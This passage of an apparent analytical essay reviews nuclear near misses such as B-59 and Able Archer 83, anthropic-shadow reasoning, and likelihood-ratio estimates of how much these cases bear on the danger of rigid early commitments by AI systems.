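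Chatham House's 2014 report *Too Close for Comfort* concludes that the chance of inadvertent nuclear use was higher than most people thought, and that individuals prevented it several times through cautious judgement, often against orders. It considers the overall risk high because the consequences would be so terrible.

The 13 incidents differ widely. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile fired from a submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin spent several minutes on the telephone with one of the briefcases for authorising a launch in front of him. In October 1973, early in a war with Egypt and Syria, Israel's defence minister proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration. According to an aide who later described the meeting, Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. The outcome in 1995 depended on people working out in time what a radar signal meant,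 whereas Meir seems to have had no wish to approve the proposal she was given.

The list of 13 incidents would look the same whether each had a 0.1% or a 10% chance of ending in nuclear use. At 0.1% each, the chance that at least one would have done so was about 1.3%. At 10% each, it was about 75%. Both figures treat the incidents as independent, which events from the same rivalry probably were not.

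Lewis and colleagues do not estimate how close any incident came to nuclear use, and they think no one will ever be able to say exactly. Their evidence should worry a reader who thought inadvertent nuclear use was practically impossible, but it gives a reader who already put the chance at around 1% a year much less reason to change her mind.

### The torpedo on B-59

On 27 October 1962, American destroyers near Cuba were trying to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface by dropping practice depth charges, which make a loud bang but do little harm. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but nobody had told the submarines' crews. John Peterson, a lieutenant on one of the destroyers, said forty years later that his crew had also dropped hand grenades, packed in toilet-roll tubes so that they would explode near the hull.

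The best-known account of what happened on board comes from Vadim Orlov, who headed the submarine's radio intercept team. A Russian journalist published his story in 1995. According to Orlov, Captain Valentin Savitsky could not reach the General Staff and thought war might already have begun. He ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo and shouted that they would sink the Americans even if they died doing it. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, a political officer, helped calm him, and B-59 surfaced.

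Arkhipov gave his only known public account at a conference in Moscow in 1997. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group at George Washington University, published it in English. In his version, the dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced to charge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, fired more than 300 cannon shells and blinded the men there with searchlights. Arkhipov said Savitsky could not understand what was happening and might instinctively have ordered an emergency dive. Once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the planes had been firing at it or past it. Arkhipov said it became clear within a couple of minutes that they were firing past it. He said nothing about his own part, and he used the word "nuclear" only when he mentioned the headline of the 1995 article.

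Two other crew members, the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko and the navigator Viktor Mikhailov, later supported the claim that Savitsky had ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. Neither saw what happened between Savitsky and Arkhipov on the conning tower. The fullest description of that moment comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine. In 2012 he said that Savitsky had panicked and tried to go below, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

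Some of the brigade's other commanders have doubted that Savitsky gave such an order. They were not on board either, and the commanders had tried for decades to keep the incident quiet. The report they drafted for their superiors in December 1962 does not mention it. Arkhipov also had a motive to play down the incident, since he regarded the 1995 article as part of a campaign to defame Soviet military leaders. His admission that Savitsky could have interpreted the American actions as war is therefore more convincing than his silence about the torpedo.

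Savitsky probably believed for a short time that he was under attack, and he fairly likely called for the torpedo. But Orlov places that call underwater, amid the depth charges, while Ketov places it on the surface, under searchlights, so their accounts support each other less than they seem to.

It is harder to say how close Savitsky came to firing. According to Lewis and colleagues, a nuclear launch from B-59 needed the agreement of three senior officers. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Savitsky would have stuck to his order, a 5% chance that Arkhipov would have agreed and a 20% chance that the third officer would then have gone along. The chance of a launch would have been 0.1%. With chances of 50%, 30% and 70%, it would have been about 10%. The testimony does not rule out either set of figures. All three men had also spent weeks in extreme heat and foul air with very little water,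 so if one had lost his judgement, the others might soon have lost theirs.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff officers rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board two months earlier, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe. In the popular account, Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and prepared to strike first.

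Much of this story comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence. He remembered a telegram sent from Moscow on 8 or 9 November that reported an alert at American bases. He connected it with RYaN, a Soviet-bloc project to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack.

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots was in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe. During the Able Archer exercise, he saw that some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on alert. He told his commander that they were probably reacting to the exercise and that there was too little evidence to justify raising the American alert level. When he later learned what Gordievsky had reported, he came to believe that war had been close, and he wrote a memorandum about it in January 1989, shortly before he retired.

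His memorandum prompted a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel. The board reported in February 1990 that some Soviet leaders had genuinely feared a sudden American attack, and it criticised earlier analysts for playing down the danger. An intelligence estimate of May 1984 had concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The board was more cautious about the exercise itself, writing that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" and that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge.

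Miles objects that nearly all this evidence shows what people in the West thought Soviet leaders were thinking. He found little sign of alarm in the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies. East German officers knew Able Archer's script in advance and noted that its nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote barely more than a page about the exercise. RYaN was still a research project, and a month before the exercise the head of KGB foreign intelligence said that the central decisions about it had not yet been made.

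Miles also notes that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, had held an emergency meeting about the Korean airliner, but discussed only domestic business at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day NATO's script moved to the use of nuclear weapons. The army would hardly have relaxed then if it had feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack.

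The argument started again in 2021, when the State Department published Perroots's memorandum. Nate Jones, who had edited a collection of documents about the exercise, and the journalist David Hoffman wrote in the *Washington Post* that it showed the war scare was real. Fred Kaplan wrote in *Slate* that Soviet commanders had taken steps to retaliate. Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, replied that Perroots's analysts had inferred that the aircraft were loaded for nuclear war from the jamming equipment they carried. Nobody had seen a nuclear weapon on one of them. He also thought Moscow would have alerted far more than a few air units if it had expected nuclear war.

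His own evidence has gaps. East German officers may not have known what worried the Soviet General Staff. The main Soviet archives are still closed, so he also relies on retired Soviet officers, who were speaking long afterwards and may not have wanted to admit to panic. One of them, General Viktor Esin of the missile forces, said they knew NATO was only holding an exercise. Lewis and colleagues quote more of what appears to be the same interview, in which Esin adds that they "couldn't fully eliminate the possibility" of a real strike.

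Even so, Miles has the better case on the main question. The evidence makes it very unlikely that Soviet leaders came close to ordering a first strike, though it does less to rule out fear at lower levels. For war to follow, that fear would have had to spread from a few air units to the General Staff and then to the Politburo, even though Soviet listeners monitoring NATO's channels for releasing nuclear weapons heard no real order. If Perroots had persuaded his commander to raise the American alert level, the danger would have been greater, but most of those safeguards would have remained.

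### Secrecy and retelling

The public did not hear about B-59 for more than thirty years, and there are probably other incidents it still has not heard about. Lewis and colleagues found no reported case of near inadvertent use in China and very little information about North Korea. They warn that Britain and the United States may look more accident-prone than other countries only because they have released more documents. Governments can also have political reasons for playing an incident down. The State Department asked for a sanitised version of the 1984 estimate to show NATO allies, some of whom were taking the new American missiles.

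Retelling can make a near miss seem better documented than it is, and can exaggerate the details. Miles traces most of the evidence for the Able Archer story to four publications that all repeat Gordievsky's recollections, so later books that repeat the story don't add independent evidence. Lewis and colleagues report that the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, took part in the exercise, but Miles found no evidence of this, and her diary for that week is full of other meetings. Lewis and colleagues also say that each of the four Soviet submarines carried three nuclear torpedoes, whereas the National Security Archive says each carried one.

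Some of the fear came from Soviet propaganda. Miles argues that Soviet leaders encouraged talk of war to turn Western opinion against the new missiles. One of their foreign policy aides later admitted, "we scared our own people."

Secrecy mainly shortens the list of incidents, while retelling mainly makes the known ones seem closer than they were, so the two distortions do not cancel out. A complete and accurate list would probably be longer and mostly less dramatic, although it might include a few serious incidents that are still secret.

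### Safeguards or luck

People who agree about the facts of an incident can still draw opposite lessons from it. Some conclude that the safeguards worked, because officers checked the warning and correctly rejected it, while others conclude that only luck prevented a disaster.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested two theories of accidents against the American nuclear record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The more optimistic one is that organisations can run dangerous technology safely if they put safety first, build in backups, train their people well and learn from mistakes. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are very complicated and leave little time to correct an error. Sagan found that the record fitted Perrow's theory better.

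One of his examples began on the night of 25 October 1962, when a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. The intruder was probably a bear. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots who thought war had started ran to interceptors armed with nuclear missiles. An officer drove onto the runway and signalled them to stop. An alarm system meant to make the bases safer had created the danger. A defender of the safeguards could answer that the mistake got no further than a runway, and that the planes' missiles were for shooting down bombers, not for attacking the Soviet Union.

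Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House study, argued in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that experts and officials are too confident that people can control nuclear crises. He calls an outcome lucky if it was good for reasons unrelated to anyone's control, or even because a control failed. Petrov's alarm is an example of the second kind of luck if his orders were to pass the warning on.

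Both safeguards and luck played a part on B-59. The rule that three officers had to agree was a safeguard. If Ketov is right, it was luck that the man got stuck on the stairs. Arkhipov's presence was somewhere in between. As the brigade's chief of staff, he was sailing with one of its four submarines, but nobody had assigned him to B-59 in order to calm its captain.

Whether a safeguard or luck prevented a disaster depends on whether the same thing would work again, and a single incident is weak evidence about that. For example, a barrier that would hold 99 times in 100 is only about twice as likely to hold in a single incident as one that would hold 50 times in 100.

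Most people do not seem to reason about near misses this carefully. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, students and NASA staff read about a manager whose decisions on a space mission had led to success, to failure, or to a near miss that avoided failure only by chance. They rated the manager in the near miss about as highly as the successful one, although he had made the same decisions as the manager who failed. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses felt safer and chose riskier options than people who did not.

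In later work with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that the effect depends on how the event is described. People who were told only that a house had escaped damage in a past hurricane became less willing to protect themselves against the next one. This effect disappeared when the story also drew attention to harm that had almost happened. A historian can therefore make readers more or less afraid of the same nuclear incident by choosing which details to stress. These experiments were about spacecraft and storms, and trained officers may react differently to a missile warning.

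### From incidents to an annual risk

In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman tried to estimate the annual probability of nuclear war from past incidents. He looked at only one route to war, a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, and divided it into four steps.

| Step | Hellman's figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start such a crisis | 6% a year | Three such events in 50 years |
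| It grows into a crisis like that of 1962 | 1 in 3 | One of the three did |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis | 10% to 50% | Judgement |
| This leads to full-scale nuclear war | 10% to 50% | Judgement |

The first two steps give one such crisis every 50 years, or 2% a year. Multiplying this by the low figures for the other two steps gives an annual risk of 0.02%, or one in 5,000. The high figures give 0.5%, or one in 200. Over 50 years, these risks would come to about 1% and 22%. Other routes to war would increase both totals.

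Multiplying the probabilities of the last two steps gives the chance that a Cuban-type crisis would lead to full-scale nuclear war, which Hellman puts between 1% and 25%. People who lived through the Cuban missile crisis disagreed just as widely. Kennedy reportedly thought the chance of war had been between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later put the risk of nuclear escalation at no more than about one in a hundred.

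Hellman's range is also too narrow, because he treats the second step as known. With one case in three, the exact 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.8% to 91%. Using those limits in place of one third would widen his range to between about one in 200,000 and one in 74 a year. That overstates the uncertainty somewhat, since it assumes that every figure is at its extreme at once, but the data clearly cannot support a precise answer, and deciding which three events to count was also a judgement.

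In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019), James Scouras of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory wrote that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and cover almost the whole range from impossible to certain. He favoured combining several methods, including case studies, expert judgement and models like Hellman's, because each has serious weaknesses on its own. A committee of the US National Academies, which reviewed such methods in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), stressed that there is little directly relevant data, so analysts depend on expert judgement and their own assumptions.

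A model like Hellman's is still useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who thinks his upper figure is far too high has to say which of the four steps he got wrong. But none of the steps is about commitments, so even a reliable overall estimate would not show whether rigid plans had raised the risk.

### Which incidents involved a commitment

The table sorts by source of danger the 13 incidents that Lewis and colleagues describe. The grouping differs from theirs, and some of the choices are debatable.

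| Main source of the danger | Incidents | Part played by earlier commitments |
|---|---|---|
| An error or misreading while weapons were ready for quick use | Soviet submarines and a lost American spy plane (1962); false alarms of 1979, 1980 and September 1983; Norwegian rocket (1995) | Plans and standing orders made the mistake more dangerous |
| A misleading signal or a misread exercise | False warning from a captured spy's code (1962); Able Archer (1983) | Little or none |
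| A confrontation in which governments considered, threatened or prepared nuclear use | British forces (1962); Israel (1973); India and Pakistan (1999 and 2001–02) | Some threats, but leaders could still back down |
| Loss of political control | Attempted coup in Moscow (1991) | None |

None of the 13 incidents is a clear case of a rigid commitment creating the danger. In the six in the first row, something went wrong by accident, and earlier arrangements made it more dangerous. For example, Captain Charles Maultsby's spy plane got lost near the North Pole on 27 October 1962 and flew into Soviet airspace. The Air Force sent two interceptors to bring him home. Because of the state of alert, they were carrying nuclear missiles instead of the usual conventional ones. The alert rules did not cause him to get lost, but they meant that a meeting with Soviet fighters could have turned into a nuclear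 incident.

Of the near misses, B-59 most resembles the danger of early commitment. Ketov recalled that the submarines had orders to use the nuclear torpedo if depth charges ruptured the hull, if the submarine came under fire on the surface, or if Moscow ordered it. A captain who mistook warning shots for an attack could have thought he was under fire on the surface. Like the commitments Kokotajlo imagines, the orders were issued in advance for a situation that whoever wrote them had not foreseen. They also could not have deterred the American crews, who did not know that the submarines had nuclear torpedoes. But the orders left the decision to people on board, who decided against using the torpedo.

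Petrov's case was similar in that the written protocol was rigid, but he could still use his judgement. An automatic system following the same protocol would have sent the warning up the chain of command, although someone there might still have stopped it.

Clear commitment cases are absent partly because of how Lewis and colleagues chose their incidents. They were looking for misjudgement and misperception, and they left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 mainly because they thought deliberate hedging by both sides had driven the escalation. A study of how often commitments bring states close to nuclear war would have to start with confrontations like Berlin, in which governments had publicly staked their reputations on not giving way.

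## Whether having survived biases the record

Survivorship bias distorts the evidence when people can examine only the cases that survived. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives the example of a researcher called David who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but David learns very little about the diet from this, because he could presumably have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to a hundred, he would have good evidence for the diet.

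Everyone who studies the Cold War lives in a world that survived it. If that world is like one of David's centenarians, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is poor evidence that the danger was low, and the near misses may have been much closer than they look. If it is more like a young person David picked before anyone knew what would happen, the absence of nuclear war is evidence that the danger was low.

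### The anthropic shadow

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to study them. However common giant asteroid impacts are, for example, nobody will ever find that one wiped out humanity a million years ago. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that a record free of such disasters is therefore less reassuring than it seems. They used "anthropic shadow" to mean the region of disasters that nobody could observe, and thought it leads scientists who rely on the geological record to underestimate the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes.

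Their simplest model, which Ćirković had first sketched in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), uses two numbers. *P* is the chance that a catastrophe happens in some stretch of time, and *Q* is the chance that humanity survives it. Given that people still exist afterwards, the probability that the catastrophe is in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

Dividing *P* by this probability gives what they call the overconfidence parameter:

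(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*.

In their example, an enormous volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of a thousand planets like Earth, 500 would have the eruption and 50 of those would have survivors, so 550 planets would still have people. Only 50 of those 550, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past. If the inhabitants took one in eleven as the chance of an eruption, their estimate would be too low by a factor of 5.5, which is the value of the parameter.

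The parameter grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that past frequencies are no guide to the chance of a disaster that nobody could survive. They therefore rejected a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because the Earth and the Moon have survived billions of years of more energetic cosmic-ray collisions. If one of those collisions had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe the result.

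They were mainly concerned with natural disasters. They listed nuclear war among the threats to humanity's existence, but thought that people can generally learn little from deep history about dangers they create themselves. Others have applied the idea to the Cold War. *Nuclear fine tuning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the peaceful record is misleading. It bases this on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which different outcomes occur in different branches of reality.

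### Thomas's reply

Thomas agrees that nobody could find a fatal catastrophe in their own past, but denies that this matters. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could easily have had other evidence.

He compares the anthropic shadow with a woman fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only large fish, so her catch is no evidence of how many small ones are in the pond. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish there, the size of the holes is good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she could not have caught one. Similarly, people's existence is evidence about the dangers their ancestors faced, because they would have been less likely to exist if those dangers had been great.

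Thomas extends the volcano model to many generations. Before each one, the volcano erupts with probability *P*, and life survives each eruption with probability *Q*. Jack, who lives in a late generation, knows *Q* and counts the past eruptions. Thomas argues that if the record is long enough, Jack should be confident that *P* is close to the frequency he observes, without correcting for the shadow.

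A small example shows why. Suppose Jack thinks the chance of an eruption is either one in two or one in eleven, and knows that life survives one eruption in ten. He finds one eruption in eleven generations. The table splits this evidence into two parts.

| What Jack learns | Chance of eruption it favours | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Life survived all eleven generations | One in eleven | 281 to 1 |
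| Given that it survived, there was exactly one eruption | One in two | 3.9 to 1 |
| Both facts together | One in eleven | 72 to 1 |

The middle row shows the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues. Among worlds that survive, past eruptions are rarer than the true chance would suggest, so finding even one is evidence of a higher chance. But worlds with frequent eruptions seldom survive for eleven generations, so having survived that long is much stronger evidence of a lower chance. Thomas thinks the argument for a bias leaves this out.

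Jack would get the same 72 to 1 if every eruption were harmless. Once he knows how many eruptions there were, the chance that life survived all of them depends only on *Q*, which he already knew, so he learns nothing more from survival about how often eruptions happen.

To test whether being at risk makes a difference, Thomas introduces Jill, who lives on Mars at the same time as Jack. Mars has no volcanoes that could kill her, so unlike Jack, she could have discovered that life on Earth had ended. She learns everything Jack knows about the Earth's history, and the only difference in what they know is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt, so if Jill should trust the record, Jack should too.

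This seems right, and it removes most of the shadow's force. But it requires that Jack's evidence include the fact that life on Earth survived, and that he didn't choose the Earth because it survived. Nobody picked the Earth from a collection of planets for its lack of nuclear wars, the way David picked his centenarians for their age.

When Rose (2024) shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Will Howard raised an objection in the comments. He imagined a player who repeatedly draws a ball from a jar and loses if it is red. After an unknown number of rounds, the player can either draw once more or accept a fixed 10% chance of losing. Every player who gets that far has seen no red balls, so after a long game all of them will judge the jar safe and draw again, including those whose jars are dangerous. Howard concluded that players should distrust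 their clean records.

He withdrew the objection after simulating the game. Players who survive with dangerous jars do wrongly judge them safe, but there are few such players. Suppose a thousand players have jars in which half the balls are red and another thousand have jars with none. After five rounds, about 31 of the first thousand remain, along with all of the second. A surviving player who judges her jar safe will therefore be right about 97% of the time.

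### Surviving a 50% risk

Another commenter, Trammell, used a simpler case in the discussion of Rose's post. Suppose a planet will last for at most two periods, and the risk that it is destroyed at the end of the first is equally likely to be 50% or zero. There are then four equally likely possibilities: one where the risk is 50% and the planet is destroyed, one where the risk is 50% and the planet survives, and two where there is no risk. People alive in the second period can rule out the first possibility. Only one of the remaining three has the 50% risk, so their credence in that risk should fall from one half to one third.

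The same reasoning applies to rain. If the daily chance of rain is equally likely to be 50% or zero, one dry day lowers the probability that it is 50% to one third, even though nobody's existence depends on whether it rains.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, but two rules are common. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if she were a random pick from all the observers in her world. Under the self-indication assumption, she should also think a possible world more likely the more observers it contains. In Trammell's case the rules give different answers in the first period, when self-sampling gives a 60% credence that the planet is dangerous and self-indication gives 50%. Self-sampling gives the higher figure because a dangerous world is likely to have fewer people in its second period, which makes being in the first less surprising.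 After the planet survives, both rules give one third.

Survival gives people no information only if their credence stays at one half. Trammell could think of a rule with this result, which first picks a period and then picks a world from those with somebody alive in that period. Trammell knew of no one who defends this rule.

Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the two common rules agree only if there is just one planet. If several planets share the same unknown risk, self-sampling gives the dangerous possibility a little more weight. The table applies both rules to Trammell's numbers and shows the credence that someone who has survived to the second period should give to the risk being 50%.

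| Number of planets | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 33% |
| Two | 37% | 33% |
| Very many | 40% | 33% |

In Finnveden's example, where the risk is either 50% or 10%, the credence in the higher risk after survival is 38.5% under self-sampling and 35.7% under self-indication. A small anthropic shadow therefore remains. Even with very many planets, survival reduces credence in the higher risk to well below one half. The gap between the two rules disappears if each planet's risk is independent of the others', and it shrinks if many observers exist whatever happens on these planets.

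The effect also does not depend on being in danger, since Finnveden agrees that Jill on Mars should reach the same answer as Jack under either rule. The full shadow would return only under a much stranger version of self-sampling, in which an observer compares herself just with others in the second period. With many planets, she would then learn nothing from having survived, because both possibilities include people in that period. Finnveden called this choice "kind of a wild reference class" and did not find an argument for it in the 2010 paper.

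The same calculation applies to the many-worlds argument about the Cold War, with branches of reality in place of planets. Someone always survives in some branch, but survivors are more common where the danger is low, so anyone who finds herself alive should still lower her estimate of the danger.

### Nuclear wars that leave survivors

The anthropic shadow is weaker still for nuclear war because most such wars would leave people alive. Jeff Kaufman made this point in a 2013 blog post, *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*. He was responding to the claim that nobody can tell whether mutually assured destruction kept the peace, because no one would have been left to notice if it had failed. Many people would have survived to notice, so any bias is limited by how much a war would have reduced the population.

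*One Step from Nuclear War* (Sherwin 2012) opens with an imaginary history of a war over Cuba in 1962. The war kills more than 200 million North Americans and two to four times as many people in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. The total is between 600 million and a billion deaths, plus an unknown number elsewhere, out of a world population of about 3.1 billion. Harvard Gazette (2007) gives a much lower estimate, 100 million deaths. Sherwin imagines that a historian could still have written about the war afterwards.

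Even someone who accepts the overconfidence parameter should therefore expect only a small bias. If two thirds of humanity would have survived, then *Q*, read as the share of observers who remain, is about two thirds. The parameter cannot exceed 1/*Q*, so it is at most 1.5. A large war would also have destroyed universities and archives and left survivors with more urgent things to do than study history. If only a tenth as many people could have studied the record, the limit would be 10. But Thomas's argument applies to these people as well, and on his view no correction is needed.

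The claim that survival hides the danger of the Cold War is therefore weak. The LessWrong post *Anthropics made easy?* concludes that our having survived the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. The strength of this evidence depends on which estimates of the danger one compares.

### Kennedy's odds and ten near misses

The most famous estimate of the danger is President Kennedy's. According to Theodore Sorensen's 1965 biography, Kennedy later said that the odds of the Soviet Union going all the way to war had seemed to him "somewhere between one out of three and even". He was remembering an impression, and the war he meant might not have become nuclear.

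Writers have since repeated the figure in several forms. Foreign Affairs' *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50* attributes it to Kennedy and adds that later discoveries have done "nothing to lengthen those odds". The Harvard Gazette attributes the same odds to historians judging in hindsight. Dynomight's *Datasets that change the odds you exist* (2024) gives Kennedy's estimate as 25%. All three probably go back to Kennedy's remark, though a reader might take them for separate estimates.

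The claim about later discoveries is also one-sided. The discovery that Soviet tactical weapons were in Cuba made the crisis look more dangerous than Kennedy knew, but the discoveries of Khrushchev's order not to use nuclear weapons without permission and Kennedy's apparent willingness to trade missiles publicly made it look less dangerous.

The peaceful outcome of the crisis is weak evidence against Kennedy's odds. The chance of peace was between 50% and 67% if he was right, and 99% if his adviser McGeorge Bundy was right to put the risk at one in a hundred. The outcome therefore favours Bundy's figure by a factor of 1.5 to 2. A reader who initially thought Kennedy four times as likely as Bundy to be right should still think Kennedy more likely to be right.

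A series of incidents is more informative. Suppose a reader judges that each of ten near misses had a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war. If the incidents were independent, the chance of getting through all ten was 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. If each had a 2% chance, it was 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The peaceful record therefore favours the lower figure by about 14.5 to 1. A reader who initially thought the two figures equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 6%. One who began 90% sure of the higher figure should drop to about 38%.

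This does not show that any one of the ten incidents was safe. If one had a 25% chance of leading to war and the other nine had a 0.2% chance each, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was about 74%, almost as high as if each had a 2% chance. The record is strong evidence against the idea that all ten were very dangerous, but it can't show whether a particular one was. To judge a single incident, such as the near miss on B-59, a reader still has to weigh the testimony about what happened.

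The ratio of 14.5 to 1 also depends on the incidents being independent. Suppose they all depended on one unknown fact, such as whether leaders would ever have fired on a warning alone. In the extreme case, either all ten would have led to war or none would. The chance of peace through all ten would then be 75% if the danger was 25% and 98% if it was 2%, so the record would favour the lower figure by only about 1.3 to 1. The real incidents fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme, since the false alarms shared equipment and procedures but had little in common with the crisis over Cuba.

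Adding more near misses to the list does not necessarily make the past look more dangerous. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, another LessWrong post, starts from the claim that other fields see about a hundred near misses for every accident. It assumes that there were many more nuclear near misses than people know about, and concludes that war was very probable and that we live in an unlikely world. If there were 300 incidents, each with a 1% chance of leading to war, the chance of peace would be only about 5%. But a figure that low is a reason to doubt the assumptions. If there were 300 incidents and none led to war, the average one probably had a less than 1% chance of doing so.

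Decades without nuclear war should change a reader's estimate of the risk less if she was already very sure of it. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, starts with a 1% annual chance of nuclear war, based on a 4% chance of a crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis and a 25% chance that such a crisis leads to war. After 62 years without nuclear war, someone who began with a wide range of possible risks averaging 1% should lower her estimate to about 0.64%, while someone who was almost certain of 1% should lower hers only to about 0.99%.

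Dynomight thinks much of the disagreement about survival may arise because people who consider it uninformative assume they already know the risk. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette with a revolver that is either fully loaded or empty. If he survives one pull of the trigger, he knows it is empty. But if he already knows that half the chambers are loaded, and he spins the cylinder before each pull, he learns nothing about the next pull from surviving once. He would learn just as much in either case if he fired into the ground and could not be hurt. Nobody knows the risk of nuclear war, because international politics is too complicated, so Dynomight recommends modestly lowering our estimate of it because we have survived.

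### Dangers that have changed

Jack could learn from the past because the chance of an eruption was the same in every generation. The chance of nuclear war surely changed as governments built new weapons, improved their warning systems and moved in and out of crises. A long peace is evidence about the total danger over the whole period, but very different histories can have the same total. The histories below are invented.

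| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years of peace | Chance of war this year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% throughout | 67% | 0.5% |
| 2% for the first 20 years, then zero | 67% | Zero |
| Zero for the first 76 years, then 8% | 66% | 8% |

The record is almost equally probable under all three, so it can't help anyone choose between them. To estimate the present danger, a researcher needs evidence about what has changed, such as how often alarms occur and how much time leaders have to check them. That evidence is disputed too. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum is titled *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, but one commenter objects that countries less open than the United States may have had unreported close calls.

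The same limit applies to particular war plans. If SIOP-62 had carried a 10% annual risk of nuclear war, there would still have been about an 87% chance of no nuclear war during the 16 months it was in force. The whole period since 1945, by contrast, is strong evidence against a constant annual risk that high.

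## How much the cases add to the argument for urgent AI work

Past crises matter to the argument about AI only if they should change people's estimate of how likely the danger is, and that change affects what people should do. Likelihood ratios can show how large the change might be and which assumptions it depends on.

### A combined calculation

Suppose a reader starts with a 30% probability, or odds of 3 to 7, that early rigid commitments are a serious danger for AI systems. She gives a likelihood ratio of 2 to each of the four usual examples: July 1914, SIOP-62, the Cuban missile crisis and the false alarms. If the examples are independent, she can multiply the ratios to get 16. Her odds become 48 to 7, and her probability rises to about 87%.

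But the examples are related, and if each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the four count as only about 1.6 independent cases. The combined likelihood ratio is then two to the power of 1.6, or about 3, which gives a probability of about 57%. This correction is rough because the formula for effective sample size applies to averages rather than likelihood ratios.

She should also allow for selection bias, since the list leaves out firm commitments that no rival challenged. Suppose this lowers the total ratio from 3 to 2.

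That ratio still describes the danger to states. To apply it to AI, she has to judge how closely the two dangers go together. Suppose she thinks that if rigid commitments are a serious danger for AI, there is an 80% chance that they were also one for states, and that if they are not, the chance is only 20%. The ratio for the claim about AI is then

(0.8 × 2 + 0.2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8) = 1.5,

and her probability is about 39%. The table repeats the calculation for readers who start from other probabilities.

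| Treatment of the four cases | Total ratio | Starting from 10% | Starting from 30% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16 | 64% | 87% | 94% |
| Worth 1.6 independent cases | 3 | 25% | 57% | 75% |
| Also discounted for selection and relevance | 1.5 | 14% | 39% | 60% |

All the inputs are judgements. Even the number of cases depends on whether the false alarms count as one example or several. A ratio of 2 is also generous for some cases, since SIOP-62 led to no war, and in the false alarms, earlier plans made errors more dangerous but did not cause them.

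The reader's starting probability matters most, because the cases, with a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5, can raise it by at most about 10 percentage points.

The link between states and AI limits how much the cases can add. Even if historians proved beyond doubt that rigid commitments were a serious danger to states, the ratio for AI could not exceed 0.8/0.2, or 4, and a reader who began at 30% would rise only to 63%. With 60% and 40% in place of 80% and 20%, she would reach only 39%. She would therefore learn more by finding out whether AI agents resemble states than by studying a fifth crisis.

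### Why vivid cases persuade

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials used history when they decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. He argued that officials used analogies to work out what kind of problem they faced, what was at stake and which policies might succeed, not only to justify choices they had already made. Khong thought the Korean War had the most influence. It suggested that the United States could save South Vietnam, but that China might join the war if the Americans attacked the North too hard. He thought this helped explain why President Johnson chose gradual bombing and a limited ground war over harsher options.

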